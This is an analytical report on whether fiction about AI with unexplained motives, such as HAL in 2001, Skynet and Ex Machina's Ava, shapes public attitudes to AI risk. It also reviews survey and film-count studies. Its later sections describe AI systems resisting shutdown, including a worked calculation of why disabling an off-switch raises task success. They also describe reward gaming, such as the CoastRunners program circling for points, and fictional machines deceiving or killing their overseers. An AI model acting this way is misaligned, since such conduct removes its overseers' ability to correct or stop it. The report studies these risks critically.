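# Fictional artificial minds with unexplained motives and public attitudes to AI risk

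## The claim that fiction shapes attitudes to AI risk

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on a long voyage to Jupiter. Two of the astronauts find its behaviour alarming and decide to shut down some of its functions. They talk where HAL cannot hear them, but HAL reads their lips. It casts one of them adrift while he is outside repairing an antenna, and when the other asks it to open the pod bay doors and let him back in, it answers: "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." Film robots before HAL had mostly done somebody else's bidding, and Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023) describes the scene as a genuine shock to audiences of the time. (What HAL wants, and whether the film accounts for it, is a matter for the next section.)

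Many people believe that scenes like this one taught the public to fear AI. Mental Floss' *5 Chillingly Accurate Movies That Seemingly Foresaw the Rise of AI* states as fact that Kubrick's film implanted fears of self-directed AI in "countless moviegoers' minds", and History Hit's *The Legacy of Hal 9000* likewise states that HAL has played a "pivotal role" in how the public has seen AI for half a century.

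The claim also appears in policy arguments. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "science fiction narrative" about AI, as TechSpot reported. By July he wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence its decisions, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that he has an interest here, since he sells more chips when AI grows faster and meets fewer restrictions. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, complains instead that his film had too little influence. WTOP News' *AI might be watching you, but here are some ways you can* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." Neither complaint bears on whether the danger is real, since a fear that came from a film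 can still be correct.

### Where the question comes from

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had made a version of the claim much earlier. He called "the unreasoning human fear of robots" the "Frankenstein complex" and, according to Aberystwyth University, held that Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) and its stage and film versions had enormously influenced the popular imagination. The term first appeared in his story "Little Lost Robot" in March 1947. Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* quotes the line, in which the speaker grants that the fear "has a certain justification". In 1964 Asimov complained that the pulp magazines had known only one plot, in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator". He offered his own robots as the remedy, since they had built-in safety rules, the Three Laws of Robotics. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* calls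 his account "a trifle disingenuous", because Eando Binder and others had already published stories with sympathetic robots. Binder's robot even comes across a copy of *Frankenstein* and recognises his own treatment in it, according to Robohub. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds little sign of the complex in robot stories published around 1940. Asimov was therefore probably wrong about the typical story, even though he was a specialist who had read a great many of them.

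Academics took up the question in the late 2010s. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, ran the "AI Narratives" project with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. *From Homer to HAL*, from the University of Cambridge, describes it as the first large-scale project of its kind. The Centre says intelligent machines "arrive pre-loaded with meaning" because people have imagined them for so long. The project held four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, and the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* draws on those discussions rather than on measurements of audiences. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then surveyed 1,078 people in the UK. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 14 mentioned fiction. They thought that was too few to support any conclusion, and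 left it to later work to find out whether films influence the wider public.

### What "AI risk" covers

Here, an *artificial mind* is a robot, computer or program, such as HAL, that a story presents as thinking and choosing. An *unexplained motive* is a goal that such a mind acts on, but that its makers did not give it and whose origin the story does not explain.

*AI risk* is the possibility of serious harm from real AI, and it has two main forms. *Misuse* is when people use AI to harm others, as when a fraudster clones a young man's voice and rings his mother for money. *Loss of control* is when the system acts against what its makers and users intend, as a trading program would if it kept trading after its owners ordered it to stop. Fiction includes both. HAL is an example of loss of control. The comedy *Robot & Frank*, which Mental Floss also discusses, shows misuse when an ageing thief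 gets his care robot to help with burglaries.

*Misalignment* is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. For example, if engineers train a robot to clean a room by rewarding it whenever its camera sees no dirt, the robot may learn to push the dirt under the carpet. Misalignment can cause loss of control, but it is not necessarily harmful by itself, because a misaligned system can behave well as long as both sets of goals lead to the same actions.

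*Extinction risk* is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans, for instance through a new virus that nobody survives. Either part of AI risk could cause extinction, since a terrorist might ask an AI system to design the virus or a system outside human control might release it. Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, kills three billion people, but this is not extinction because enough people survive to fight a war against it.

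### Four things an attitude can be

"Attitude" is also a loose word. Survey researchers use it for at least four things: belief about how likely AI is to cause, for example, a disaster this century; worry; general favourability, meaning whether a person likes or dislikes AI on the whole; and support for a policy, such as a law requiring developers to hold a licence. A person can be high on one of these and low on another. Somebody may think a disaster very unlikely but worry about it a lot because it would be so bad. Another person may enjoy using a chatbot every day and want strict laws.

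Cave and colleagues asked separately how worried people were about eight ideas about the future and how likely they thought each one was, and the two questions ranked the ideas differently. Among respondents, 51% were concerned that people might come to prefer AI's company to that of other humans, but only 18% thought this likely. For AI that strengthens the military with smarter weapons, 34% were concerned and 42% thought it likely. Which of these two ideas ranks higher therefore depends on the question asked. The worry question also used a single ten-point scale from "concerned" to "excited", so respondents who felt both strongly could not say so.

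It follows that "films made people afraid of AI" could be true for one of these attitudes and false for the other three.

### The claim in four premises

The claim sounds like one statement, but it needs four, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Stories often show artificial minds acting on unexplained motives.
2. Audiences carry what they have seen over to real machines.
3. Exposure to such stories (how much of them a person has seen or read) causes the attitude, and does not merely accompany it.
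4. The attitude that exposure causes is the one that polls record.

The rest of the report tests the four premises in turn. Anyone who gives each premise a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole claim only a 24% chance, so it helps to be clear about what each one means.

In the premise about how often such stories occur, "often" could refer to the number of titles or the number of viewers. One *Terminator* may matter more than a hundred novels that hardly anyone has read, so a low count of titles would weaken the claim but not refute it.

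Viewers know that HAL is made up, so applying his story to real machines is a further step, though people do sometimes seem to take it. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer that cannot tell a game from a real nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film the week it came out and asked his military leaders how realistic it was. WTOP News traces early security measures in government computer systems to their answer. Those measures addressed break-ins like the teenager's, not the machine's confusion, so a viewer can take a story about a machine seriously and come away worried about people.

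Fiction may not be the cause of public fears about AI. Film-makers may be following those fears instead of creating them. Michigan Public says that Hollywood "concentrates on exploiting our fears". A study of more than 50 films, which The Conversation describes, treats them as a source on human attitudes to AI and finds the fear remarkably constant over the decades. If films are good evidence of what people already felt, their contents can't also prove that they produced the feeling. The machines themselves may also be frightening. Asimov wrote in 1981, in a passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, that "as the human control decreases, the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion". On that account, people would fear a runaway machine even without fiction. Or the news may be affecting how people see the films. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, present the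 old killer-AI films as feeling "more real than ever" today.

People might learn a fairly specific fear from HAL, that a machine will turn on those who depend on it. A poll that asks whether people are "concerned about AI" also counts those who expect to lose their jobs or be defrauded. Even a narrower question can fail to measure the fear of a machine revolt. The closest item in *Scary Robots*, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", mentions neither a motive nor any harm.

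### Correlation, experiment and the size of an effect

Most evidence about causes comes from surveys or experiments, and readers need a few tools to weigh it. All the numbers below are invented.

A *correlation* is a tendency of two things to go together among people whom no researcher has interfered with. The usual measure is the *correlation coefficient*, written r, which runs from −1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which one thing falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together). In an invented example, five people have seen 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 films about dangerous computers, and they rate their worry about AI at 3, 5, 4, 6 and 7 out of ten. The averages are 2 films and a worry of 5. Multiplying each person's difference from the average number of films by their difference from the average worry, then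 adding the five products, gives 9. The squared differences add up to 10 for films and 10 for worry, so r is 9 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 0.9, which is very strong. The square of r is the share of the variation in worry that a straight line through the data accounts for, which is 81% here but would be just 1% if r were 0.1.

Even if robot films have no effect on attitudes to AI, *self-selection* can produce a strong correlation between the two, because people who choose to watch the films may already differ from those who don't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are uneasy about technology in general. Half of them worry about AI, as do a tenth of the other 800, whatever they watch. If 120 of the uneasy people and 160 of the others watch robot films, 76 of the 280 viewers worry (60 uneasy people and 16 others), or 27%, compared with 104 of the 720 non-viewers, or 14%. Viewers are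 almost twice as likely to worry, although the films had no effect. Self-selection can also hide a real effect. If science fiction mostly attracts people who love technology, its audience could seem relaxed about AI even if the films had made them less so.

An *experiment* avoids this problem because the researcher randomly assigns people to films. Suppose 100 volunteers watch a film about a murderous computer, and another 100, the *control group*, watch a film of the same length about a sailing race. Both groups start with an average worry of 4.8. Afterwards the first group's average has risen by 0.7, to 5.5, but the control group's has also risen, to 5.0, perhaps because the questionnaire made everyone think about AI. Subtracting the control group's rise of 0.2 leaves 0.5 as the effect of the computer film. However, the experiment covers only one film and usually one afternoon, while the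 claim about HAL concerns decades of viewing.

Whether a gap of 0.5 points is large depends on how widely people's scores vary. The *standardised difference* (d) divides the gap between the groups by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a person's score from the average. If the standard deviation in the invented experiment is 2 points, d is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. With scores in the usual bell shape, the average viewer of the computer film would then be more worried than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. With only 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen, so a careful researcher would want to repeat the experiment before believing the result. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1, so readers can compare the size of an experimental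 result with that of a survey result.

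## What counts as an unexplained motive

To measure how common unexplained motives are in fiction, two people who have watched the same film must be able to agree on whether it contains one. This is difficult because most dangerous machines in stories give some reason for what they do, but that reason does not always explain the goal behind the act.

Two questions settle most cases:

1. Did the people who made or own the machine give it this goal?
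2. If they did not, can the audience learn from the story where the goal came from?

A machine's motive is unexplained only if neither its programming nor its experience accounts for it. Suppose a household robot locks the front door and tells the family that it wants to keep them inside. That explains why it locked the door, but not why it wants them inside. The motive would be explained if the manufacturer had programmed the robot to keep people indoors during storms, or if the robot had seen a child run in front of a car the day before. If it began locking doors one morning without any such programming or experience, its motive would be unexplained.

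A motive counts as explained even if the explanation is poor or incomplete. A story that attributes a robot's hatred to years of beatings has explained the hatred, even if it never explains how a machine can hate. Under a stricter rule, almost every disobedient robot would count as having an unexplained motive. But the explanation must be in the work itself, because someone who has seen only the film won't know about an explanation given in a sequel, a novel or an interview with the director.

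### Goals that have an origin

Ash, the science officer in *Alien* (1979), breaks quarantine to let in a crewman with a creature clamped to his face, and later protects the creature. His crewmates don't know that he is a robot, or that the company that owns the ship has ordered him to bring the creature home even if the crew die. His conduct is puzzling for most of the film. But he is pursuing his owners' goal, so the answer to the first question is yes, and *Alien* is a story about misuse.

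Other machines follow an instruction too literally or too far. The military computer in *WarGames* exists to run simulated wars, and once the teenager has started one it keeps trying to win. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer whose job is to prevent war joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world, using nuclear missiles to enforce obedience. VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), works under Asimov's Three Laws, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. It observes that humans wage wars and poison the planet, and decides to protect them by ruling them. The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) have orders to "guard men from harm", and end up forbidding nearly everything that people enjoy. One could argue over the first question here,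 since nobody asked Colossus to rule anybody, but the result is the same either way, because even if ruling the world is a new goal, the audience knows where it came from.

Instructions can also conflict. In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium. A man has ordered it to fetch some, but there is danger near the pool, and at a certain distance the robot's duty to obey exactly balances its duty to protect itself. The robot has no wish to circle the pool, but the story fully explains why it does.

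In stories of grievance, the machine has a goal of its own. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is set in a factory that makes artificial workers. They revolt and kill every human except one. By then the audience has heard a robot called Radius declare that he wants no master, and a scientist confess that he altered the robots to make them more like people. The replicants in *Blade Runner* (1982) are artificial people with a four-year lifespan who come to Earth to demand more life from the man who designed them. Their makers had expected them to develop feelings and had shortened their lives as a precaution. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military computer called AM has killed all but five people, whom it tortures. One of the five explains that AM hates humanity because its builders gave it a mind and nothing to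 do with it. He may be wrong, because AM has tampered with its prisoners' minds, but he does offer an explanation for its hatred.

Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973) gives almost no explanation for its robot's behaviour. Guests at an Old West amusement park pay to shoot robots, until a robot gunslinger that has always lost its duels kills a guest and hunts his friend across the park. The technicians have noticed faults spreading from one area to the next like a disease, and one of them remarks that other computers designed some of the machines, so nobody knows exactly how they work. A spreading fault could explain why the safety limits failed, but not why a robot without limits would pursue one man for so long. A sceptic might reply that the gunslinger has no new goal, since its makers built it to pick fights and it has only stopped losing them. The long pursuit slightly favours counting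 the motive as unexplained. The 2016 television series does explain why its robots turn on people. They begin to remember what guests have done to them, and one of their makers wants them to rebel.

### HAL

The killings in *2001* follow an apparent mistake by HAL, which reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, can find nothing wrong with the part, and a second HAL 9000 on Earth concludes that the first has made an error, so the two men discuss shutting HAL down. HAL then casts Poole adrift and kills three crew members who are in hibernation.

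In dialogue posted by the University of Illinois, HAL gives Bowman two reasons for not opening the doors. HAL says the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", and it knows that Bowman and his crewmate were planning to disconnect it. HAL's makers gave it the mission, so a viewer could look no further and say that HAL is ruthlessly doing its job.

That does not explain why HAL reported a fault that did not exist, or when finishing the mission became worth five lives. The film contains some clues. Shortly before reporting the fault, HAL tells Bowman that it suspects there are "some extremely odd things about this mission". After disconnecting HAL, Bowman learns from a recorded briefing that HAL alone had known the real purpose of the voyage, which was to follow up a radio signal from an object buried on the Moon. An attentive viewer can work out that HAL had a secret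 to keep and that keeping it may have done some damage, but no character in the film draws that conclusion. In the plea that Shmoop quotes, HAL admits only to "some very poor decisions recently".

Many other causes would fit what happens on screen. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) suggests a blown fuse, a loose connector, a chip disrupted by cosmic rays, or a slow drift into emotional imbalance under the stress of the voyage. He also points out that the error might need no special cause. As its name indicates, HAL uses heuristics, shortcuts that save time by leaving some possibilities unexamined, so it was always going to be wrong occasionally. Dennett thinks the weakest point in Arthur C. Clarke's story is the idea that such a computer could be incapable of error.

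Clarke wrote his novel alongside the screenplay and published it a few months after the film opened. Unlike the film, the novel explains why HAL kills, as The Register's *2001* (2018) notes. LitCharts' *2001* summarises the explanation, which is in chapter 27. HAL's makers built it to process information without error, then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. Concealment filled HAL with what "in a human being, would have been called guilt", in a passage LitCharts quotes. Under the strain it began to make mistakes without recognising them. It might still have coped if nobody had threatened to disconnect it, but it had never been unconscious and took disconnection to be death. HAL therefore decided to remove the source of its frustrations and then continue the mission alone, following orders it already had for the ultimate emergency. In the novel, HAL therefore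 kills because of conflicting instructions and, additionally, to defend itself.

The film could easily have contained the same explanation. In a draft screenplay dated December 1965, which survives in The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, an expert at Mission Control called Simonson sends Bowman a message about what went wrong. He plays a tape on which Poole asks whether the voyage merely continues the space programme, and HAL, lying under orders, says that it does. Simonson believes these orders clashed with the rest of HAL's programming, which rewarded truthfulness, and that HAL developed "neurotic symptoms". The symptoms centred on the radio link with Earth, he suggests, perhaps because HAL blamed the people there for its condition. "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," he says, though he calls the whole theory "very speculative". Another draft had a second HAL on board.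 Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* says its role was to explain the first one's behaviour, although in the lines shown it tells Bowman only that HAL has become "dangerously unreliable".

*What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) traces, through the Kubrick archive, how Kubrick dropped the narration and drastically cut the dialogue and explanatory scenes between November 1967 and the summer of 1968. Kubrick told *Playboy* that he did not want to provide "a verbal road map" that viewers would feel obliged to follow. He was still interested in HAL's inner life, however. Abrams quotes a script of February 1966, mostly Kubrick's own work, that describes HAL as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure".

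Kubrick explained HAL's behaviour differently from Clarke. In an interview in *The Film Director as Superstar*, he told Joseph Gelmis, who met him in 1968 and corresponded with him through 1969, that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". He didn't mention the secret or the order to lie. He said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine cleverer than people and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, hate and envy. Such a machine, he said, could become "as incomprehensible as a human being" and have a nervous breakdown.

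The two accounts may be compatible, since Clarke's explains the first mistake and Kubrick's explains the reaction to it, but they imply different dangers. If Clarke is right, the officials who insisted on secrecy could have avoided the disaster by telling the crew the truth. If Kubrick is right, any sufficiently clever machine that learns might break down in the same way, and better instructions would not help much.

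The sequel, *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984), follows Clarke. HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, discovers that the White House's National Security Council had given HAL contradictory orders. "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie," he says in a scene that USC's *2001* quotes, and HAL "became paranoid" because it did not know how. In Clarke's 1982 novel of the sequel, killing the crew is also logical, because HAL does not have to lie to dead men. USC argues that Chandra's explanation makes HAL human again and gives audiences a plausible justification for its acts. By contrast, USC writes that the 1968 film presents computers as growing more dangerous and unpredictable as they become more sophisticated.

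HAL's motive is barely unexplained in the 1968 film, and it is explained in the novel and in *2010*. Someone who knows all three works has an explanation even when rewatching the 1968 film.

### Skynet

Skynet changed in a similar way between films. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, repeats what he has heard about its decision. The defence computer "got smart", he says, saw all humans as a threat and not only those on the other side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Nobody in the film knows why it saw them that way.

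In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator adds a step to the story. Skynet learns at a growing rate and becomes self-aware at 2.14 one August morning. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back. That makes the attack self-defence, so the second answer is yes. The film does not explain why a computer should mind being switched off, but the rule about how far back an explanation must go does not require it to.

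### Ava and Samantha

Viewers who accept the test can still disagree about some machines. In *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a programmer named Caleb to his house to judge whether a robot named Ava has a mind. Ava persuades Caleb to help her escape, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and walks out, leaving Caleb locked in.

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could escape, and that Caleb was the only way out he had left her. Some viewers will take this to mean that Nathan programmed her to want to leave. Others will say that he gave her only the opportunity, and that the wish was hers. The motive is explained on either reading. On the second, it obviously comes from her captivity and from the fear of being switched off that she has mentioned to Caleb.

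Her treatment of Caleb is harder to classify. He has helped her and is no longer a threat. She could let him out, but she doesn't, and she gives no reason. Perhaps she wants nobody to know what she is, or she resents him for his part in the test, or she has stopped needing him. It seems more natural to say that she has one goal, freedom, and doesn't care whether Caleb lives than to count her indifference as a second, unexplained goal.

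In *Her* (2013), a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. By the end she is talking to thousands of people at once, and she and the other operating systems leave together. She finds it hard to tell Theodore where they are going. She compares her life with him to a book she loves but can no longer live in, because the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. Her makers designed her to grow through experience, which may be enough to explain where her wish to move on came from, but viewers never learn what the systems intend to do next.

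An unexplained motive need not be hostile. In *Her*, the AIs' departure harms only the people who miss their companions, so counting machines with unexplained motives is different from counting evil ones.

### Who is in the dark

When people call a machine's motive mysterious, they may mean that the characters don't know it, that the audience doesn't, or that the author never decided. In chapter 27 of Clarke's novel, the reader knows why HAL is killing the crew, but Bowman doesn't. In *Alien*, the audience learns the motive at the same time as the crew. In *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines keep humans captive in a simulated world, the rebel leader Morpheus admits that nobody remembers which side struck first. *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of short animated films, later gave the machines a grievance by showing humans persecuting their robots and refusing to make peace with them.

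HAL's motives in the 1968 film are a mystery to the audience but were not to Kubrick. It is usually impossible to find out whether an author had an explanation. Even in HAL's case, the surviving drafts and interviews show that two authors had different explanations.

The test is what the audience knows when the work ends, because a work can only influence public attitudes through people who watched or read it. Kubrick's answer to Gelmis can't have affected a viewer who never came across it. This creates a difficulty for researchers, who often classify films by title. Two people may both report having seen *2001* when one has also read the novel and regards HAL as the victim of a bad order, and the other thinks the computer went mad. Researchers who want to know what viewers took from HAL have to ask them why they think it acted as it did.

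### How real systems could acquire unintended goals

Researchers who worry about loss of control also expect machines to act on goals that nobody meant to give them, but they offer explanations of how this could happen. These explanations are mostly less dramatic than the films.

One of them starts from training. Engineers can't write down everything they mean by a clean room or a well-played game, so they choose a measure that is close to it and reward the system when that measure goes up. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, whether or not the engineers intended it. The robot that hides dirt under the carpet is an invented example. In a real one, described in 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets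 kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored higher on average than human players.

A robot rewarded for exactly the right thing may still learn the wrong habit. For example, it might earn a point for each piece of dirty laundry it puts in the basket, in a house where the laundry is always on the bedroom floor and nothing else ever is. It may learn to collect laundry, or to collect whatever is on the bedroom floor. Both habits earn the same points, so its score doesn't show which one it learned. The difference would appear in a house where something other than laundry, such as a cat, is on the bedroom floor.

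The other explanation concerns subgoals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Staying switched on is the standard example. Suppose a system completes its task 90% of the time if left running, but there is a 20% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting paper clips, so almost any goal could give a system a motive for resisting shutdown that its makers never intended. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, credits Stephen Omohundro with the idea that self-preservation may be a basic drive, and Nick Bostrom with the idea that it may emerge without anybody programming it. Eden adds in a footnote that Omohundro's argument depends on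 several assumptions. The calculation above relies on two of them, that the system plans far enough ahead to take the switch into account and that nothing in its goal counts against disabling it.

HAL's words at the pod bay doors fit this reasoning closely. The mission matters, the astronauts were going to disconnect HAL, and a disconnected HAL can't complete the mission. Dennett makes a similar point when he imagines defending HAL in court, arguing that if HAL believed its shutdown would put the mission at risk, it faced the same dilemma a human would have faced in its place. Eden also places *2001* and *Ex Machina* among the films with "subtler and more rational AIs", in contrast to *Terminator*. Reading HAL as rational seems at odds with Kubrick's own view that HAL had a nervous breakdown, but viewers have to explain HAL's behaviour for themselves and could reach either reading.

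The films add several elements that are missing from the researchers' explanations, most obviously malice. AM hates its prisoners, and Eden describes the computer in *The Terminator* as malevolent too. Eden reports that nearly all the careful writing on the subject rejects this picture and attributes the danger to indifference. Stephen Hawking illustrated this with a person in charge of a green energy project who floods an anthill to build a dam, despite having nothing against ants. Ava's treatment of Caleb illustrates this indifference better than anything Skynet does.

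Fiction also adds a sudden awakening. Skynet becomes self-aware at a particular minute and acquires its goals at the same time. Eden writes that serious accounts reject the idea of human traits "popping into existence" in a machine. In the laundry example, the robot acquires its odd habit gradually, over many rounds of training. The habit could still look like an awakening to the new owners, who would see a robot with a perfect record go after the cat on its first morning.

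A machine also doesn't have to be conscious to have a goal that its makers didn't choose. Dennett's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Kasparov understood the purpose of one of its attacks only afterwards, and at one point it took a pawn while its own king was under fierce attack, which none of its designers would have dared to do. They had given it the aim of winning, but it set the smaller aims along the way itself. Dennett thinks it makes sense to credit Deep Blue with beliefs and desires about the game, since they explain and predict its moves, without supposing that it had much of an inner life. He thinks HAL would need a good deal more than this to be guilty of murder, but it could be dangerous without anything more.

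The stories are right that the makers did not choose the goal. *Colossus* is the clearest example. Its designers asked for an end to war and got one by a method they had failed to rule out, much as OpenAI's researchers got a high score in a boat race. The HAL of Clarke's novel shows what can happen when two instructions can't both be obeyed, and the Skynet of 1991 acts to prevent its own shutdown. In all three, the audience knows where the goal came from. So the stories closest to the research are mostly ones that explain the motive. The Skynet of 1984, whose motive is unexplained, has little in common with the research beyond the machine's disobedience. *Westworld* is a partial exception, because a technician remarks that nobody knows exactly how the robots work. Engineers who train a system by reward don't write its goals down anywhere either, and if it started to behave like the gunslinger,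 they might be no better able to say why.

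## How common such depictions are

Researchers and hobbyists have counted hostile machines, helpful machines and ruined futures in fiction, in one case across thousands of films. None recorded where a machine's goal came from, so their counts can test only the part of the first premise about how often stories present AI as dangerous.

### Dystopias in 169 films

Andrew Maynard, who studies how societies handle new technologies, could find no study that directly examined what futures AI films depict. In 2026 he did his own and described it in *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, published in Future of Being Human. He was prompted by a post in which the AI company Anthropic blamed dystopian science fiction for teaching its models to act "evil". With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, he assembled 169 films in which AI is central to the plot. The films date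 from 1927 to 2026 and come from 31 countries, in 21 languages.

He assigned each film to one of eight futures:

- **Dystopia:** people live on in a much worse world, and AI is a cause or an instrument of the decline.
- **Utopia:** life is good and stays good.
- **Protopia:** things gradually improve without ever reaching a final state.
- **Continuation:** the world is the present one with AI added.
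- **Inheritance:** machines succeed humans, and the film welcomes it.
- **Supersession:** machines defeat, displace or wipe out humans, and the film treats this as a loss.
- **Heterogeneous:** several futures exist side by side.
- **Agonistic:** the film's point is that nobody can settle which future is coming.

Dystopia was the largest category, with 32% of the films, or about 54. Continuation came second with 22%, and protopia had 12%. Maynard concludes that most AI films are not dystopian, which is true on his definitions. But he counts films in which machines wipe out humanity under supersession, and many people would call those dystopian too. Since continuation ranks second, supersession can't exceed 22%, so dystopia and supersession together make up between 32% and 54% of the films. Whether most AI films are bleak could therefore depend on how one groups them.

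The share of films that are dystopian has fallen since 1927, and the share that are protopian has risen. Maynard also sees a slight shift towards films about the benefits of AI. He was surprised that American films were the least dystopian among those from the five countries and regions he compared. The trends over time are for all the countries combined, so trends within individual countries could differ.

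Maynard checked the results for robustness, but he acknowledges that the categories are subjective and that another person might sort the films differently. He calls Claude his "not-always-reliable research assistant" and says the work isn't yet of publication quality. He also didn't give more weight to films that more people saw.

The kind of future a film depicts also does not reliably indicate how it portrays AI. A film in which a robot murders its owner but the rest of the world goes on as before is classed as a continuation. Maynard therefore coded separately whether each film presents its AI mainly as a risk, a benefit, background or a mix. He found some continuations with risky AI and some dystopias with beneficial AI.

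### Villains in plot summaries

The newsletter Stat Significant made a much larger count, of AI characters themselves, in *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*. Its author trained a model to classify more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries by whether the film had an AI character and whether that character was a friend or a foe. AI characters became more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films. About half of the AI characters are villains, a proportion that has hardly changed in seventy years.

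Half is more than Maynard's third, but the two figures are compatible because a villain may lose, leaving the world no worse than before. The trends are also compatible. Suppose one decade produces 10 AI films, 5 of them dystopian, and a later decade produces 40, 12 of them dystopian. The dystopian share has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the number of dystopian films has more than doubled. In Stuff's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (2024), Paula Murphy describes a study that found the fear of AI constant over the decades. That finding could also be right, since a fear can persist in films while they take up other themes as well.

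The newsletter's author also takes the result to mean that, according to mainstream entertainment, there is a roughly 50% chance that AI will seek to annihilate humanity. The count doesn't support that, because a character can be a foe without having that goal. Ash in *Alien* is a villain, but he wants to deliver a creature to his employers, and a robot that a gangster sends to rob a bank would probably count as a foe too. The article gives no error rate for the model, so it is unclear how often it misclassified characters.

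Counts of AI films differ from source to source. In *Threat, liberation and relationship*, Kurpicz-Briki (2024) writes that a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 results in 2020. Nadine Hammele, whose book she describes, first had to set criteria for which of them to analyse. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched the same database for films about robots and AI and ended up with 113. *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, Boyd's attempt for a film site to work out how often AI kills or enslaves everyone, uses 157.

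The study by Peiro and colleagues has the advantage of peer review. They analysed 565 pages of synopses with Alceste, a program that groups passages by the words they share. A passage about soldiers, attacks and weapons would probably fall into a different group from one about love and marriage. The program sorted the passages into six classes, from which the researchers derived four representations of AI. In two of them AI works for humanity, either as an individual or as a system, and in the other two it works against humanity. This doesn't show that AI works against humanity in half of all films, because some representations may be far more common than others.

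### Novels and other stories

The machines look friendlier in novels. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, asked six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science-fiction writers to help choose 115 fictional AIs. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels, 12 in comics, 7 in films and 3 in plays, and all but eight came from Japan or the United States. Two experts scored each AI on nine traits, such as learning ability and resemblance to humans.

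A statistical method that groups similar cases sorted the AIs into four types:

| Type | Number | Average friendliness (0 to 1) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy |
| Helpers, such as intelligent vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The average over all 115 is about 0.73. Skynet belongs to one of the friendlier groups, so a machine's type is little help in judging whether it is dangerous.

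However, these figures can't show how common friendly machines are in fiction, because the experts didn't draw a representative sample. They looked for variety, and when several AIs were alike they kept the original. A plot that a hundred writers copied would count once. This is sensible for mapping the range of ideas in science fiction, but it removes the repetition that the first premise is about.

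Two of the three researchers behind *Scary Robots* faced a similar limit in 2019, when they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life without work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
| Power over others | AI turning against us |

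These are the eight ideas that *Scary Robots* put to the British public. Control matters in all four pairs, but only the last fear, which the researchers call "uprising", necessarily involves loss of control in the sense used here. A robot that takes somebody's job, for example, may be doing what its owner bought it to do. Even an uprising may have an explained motive, as in *R.U.R.*, where the robots say why they revolt. The four pairs don't show how many of the 300 works contain an uprising, and some of the works aren't stories.

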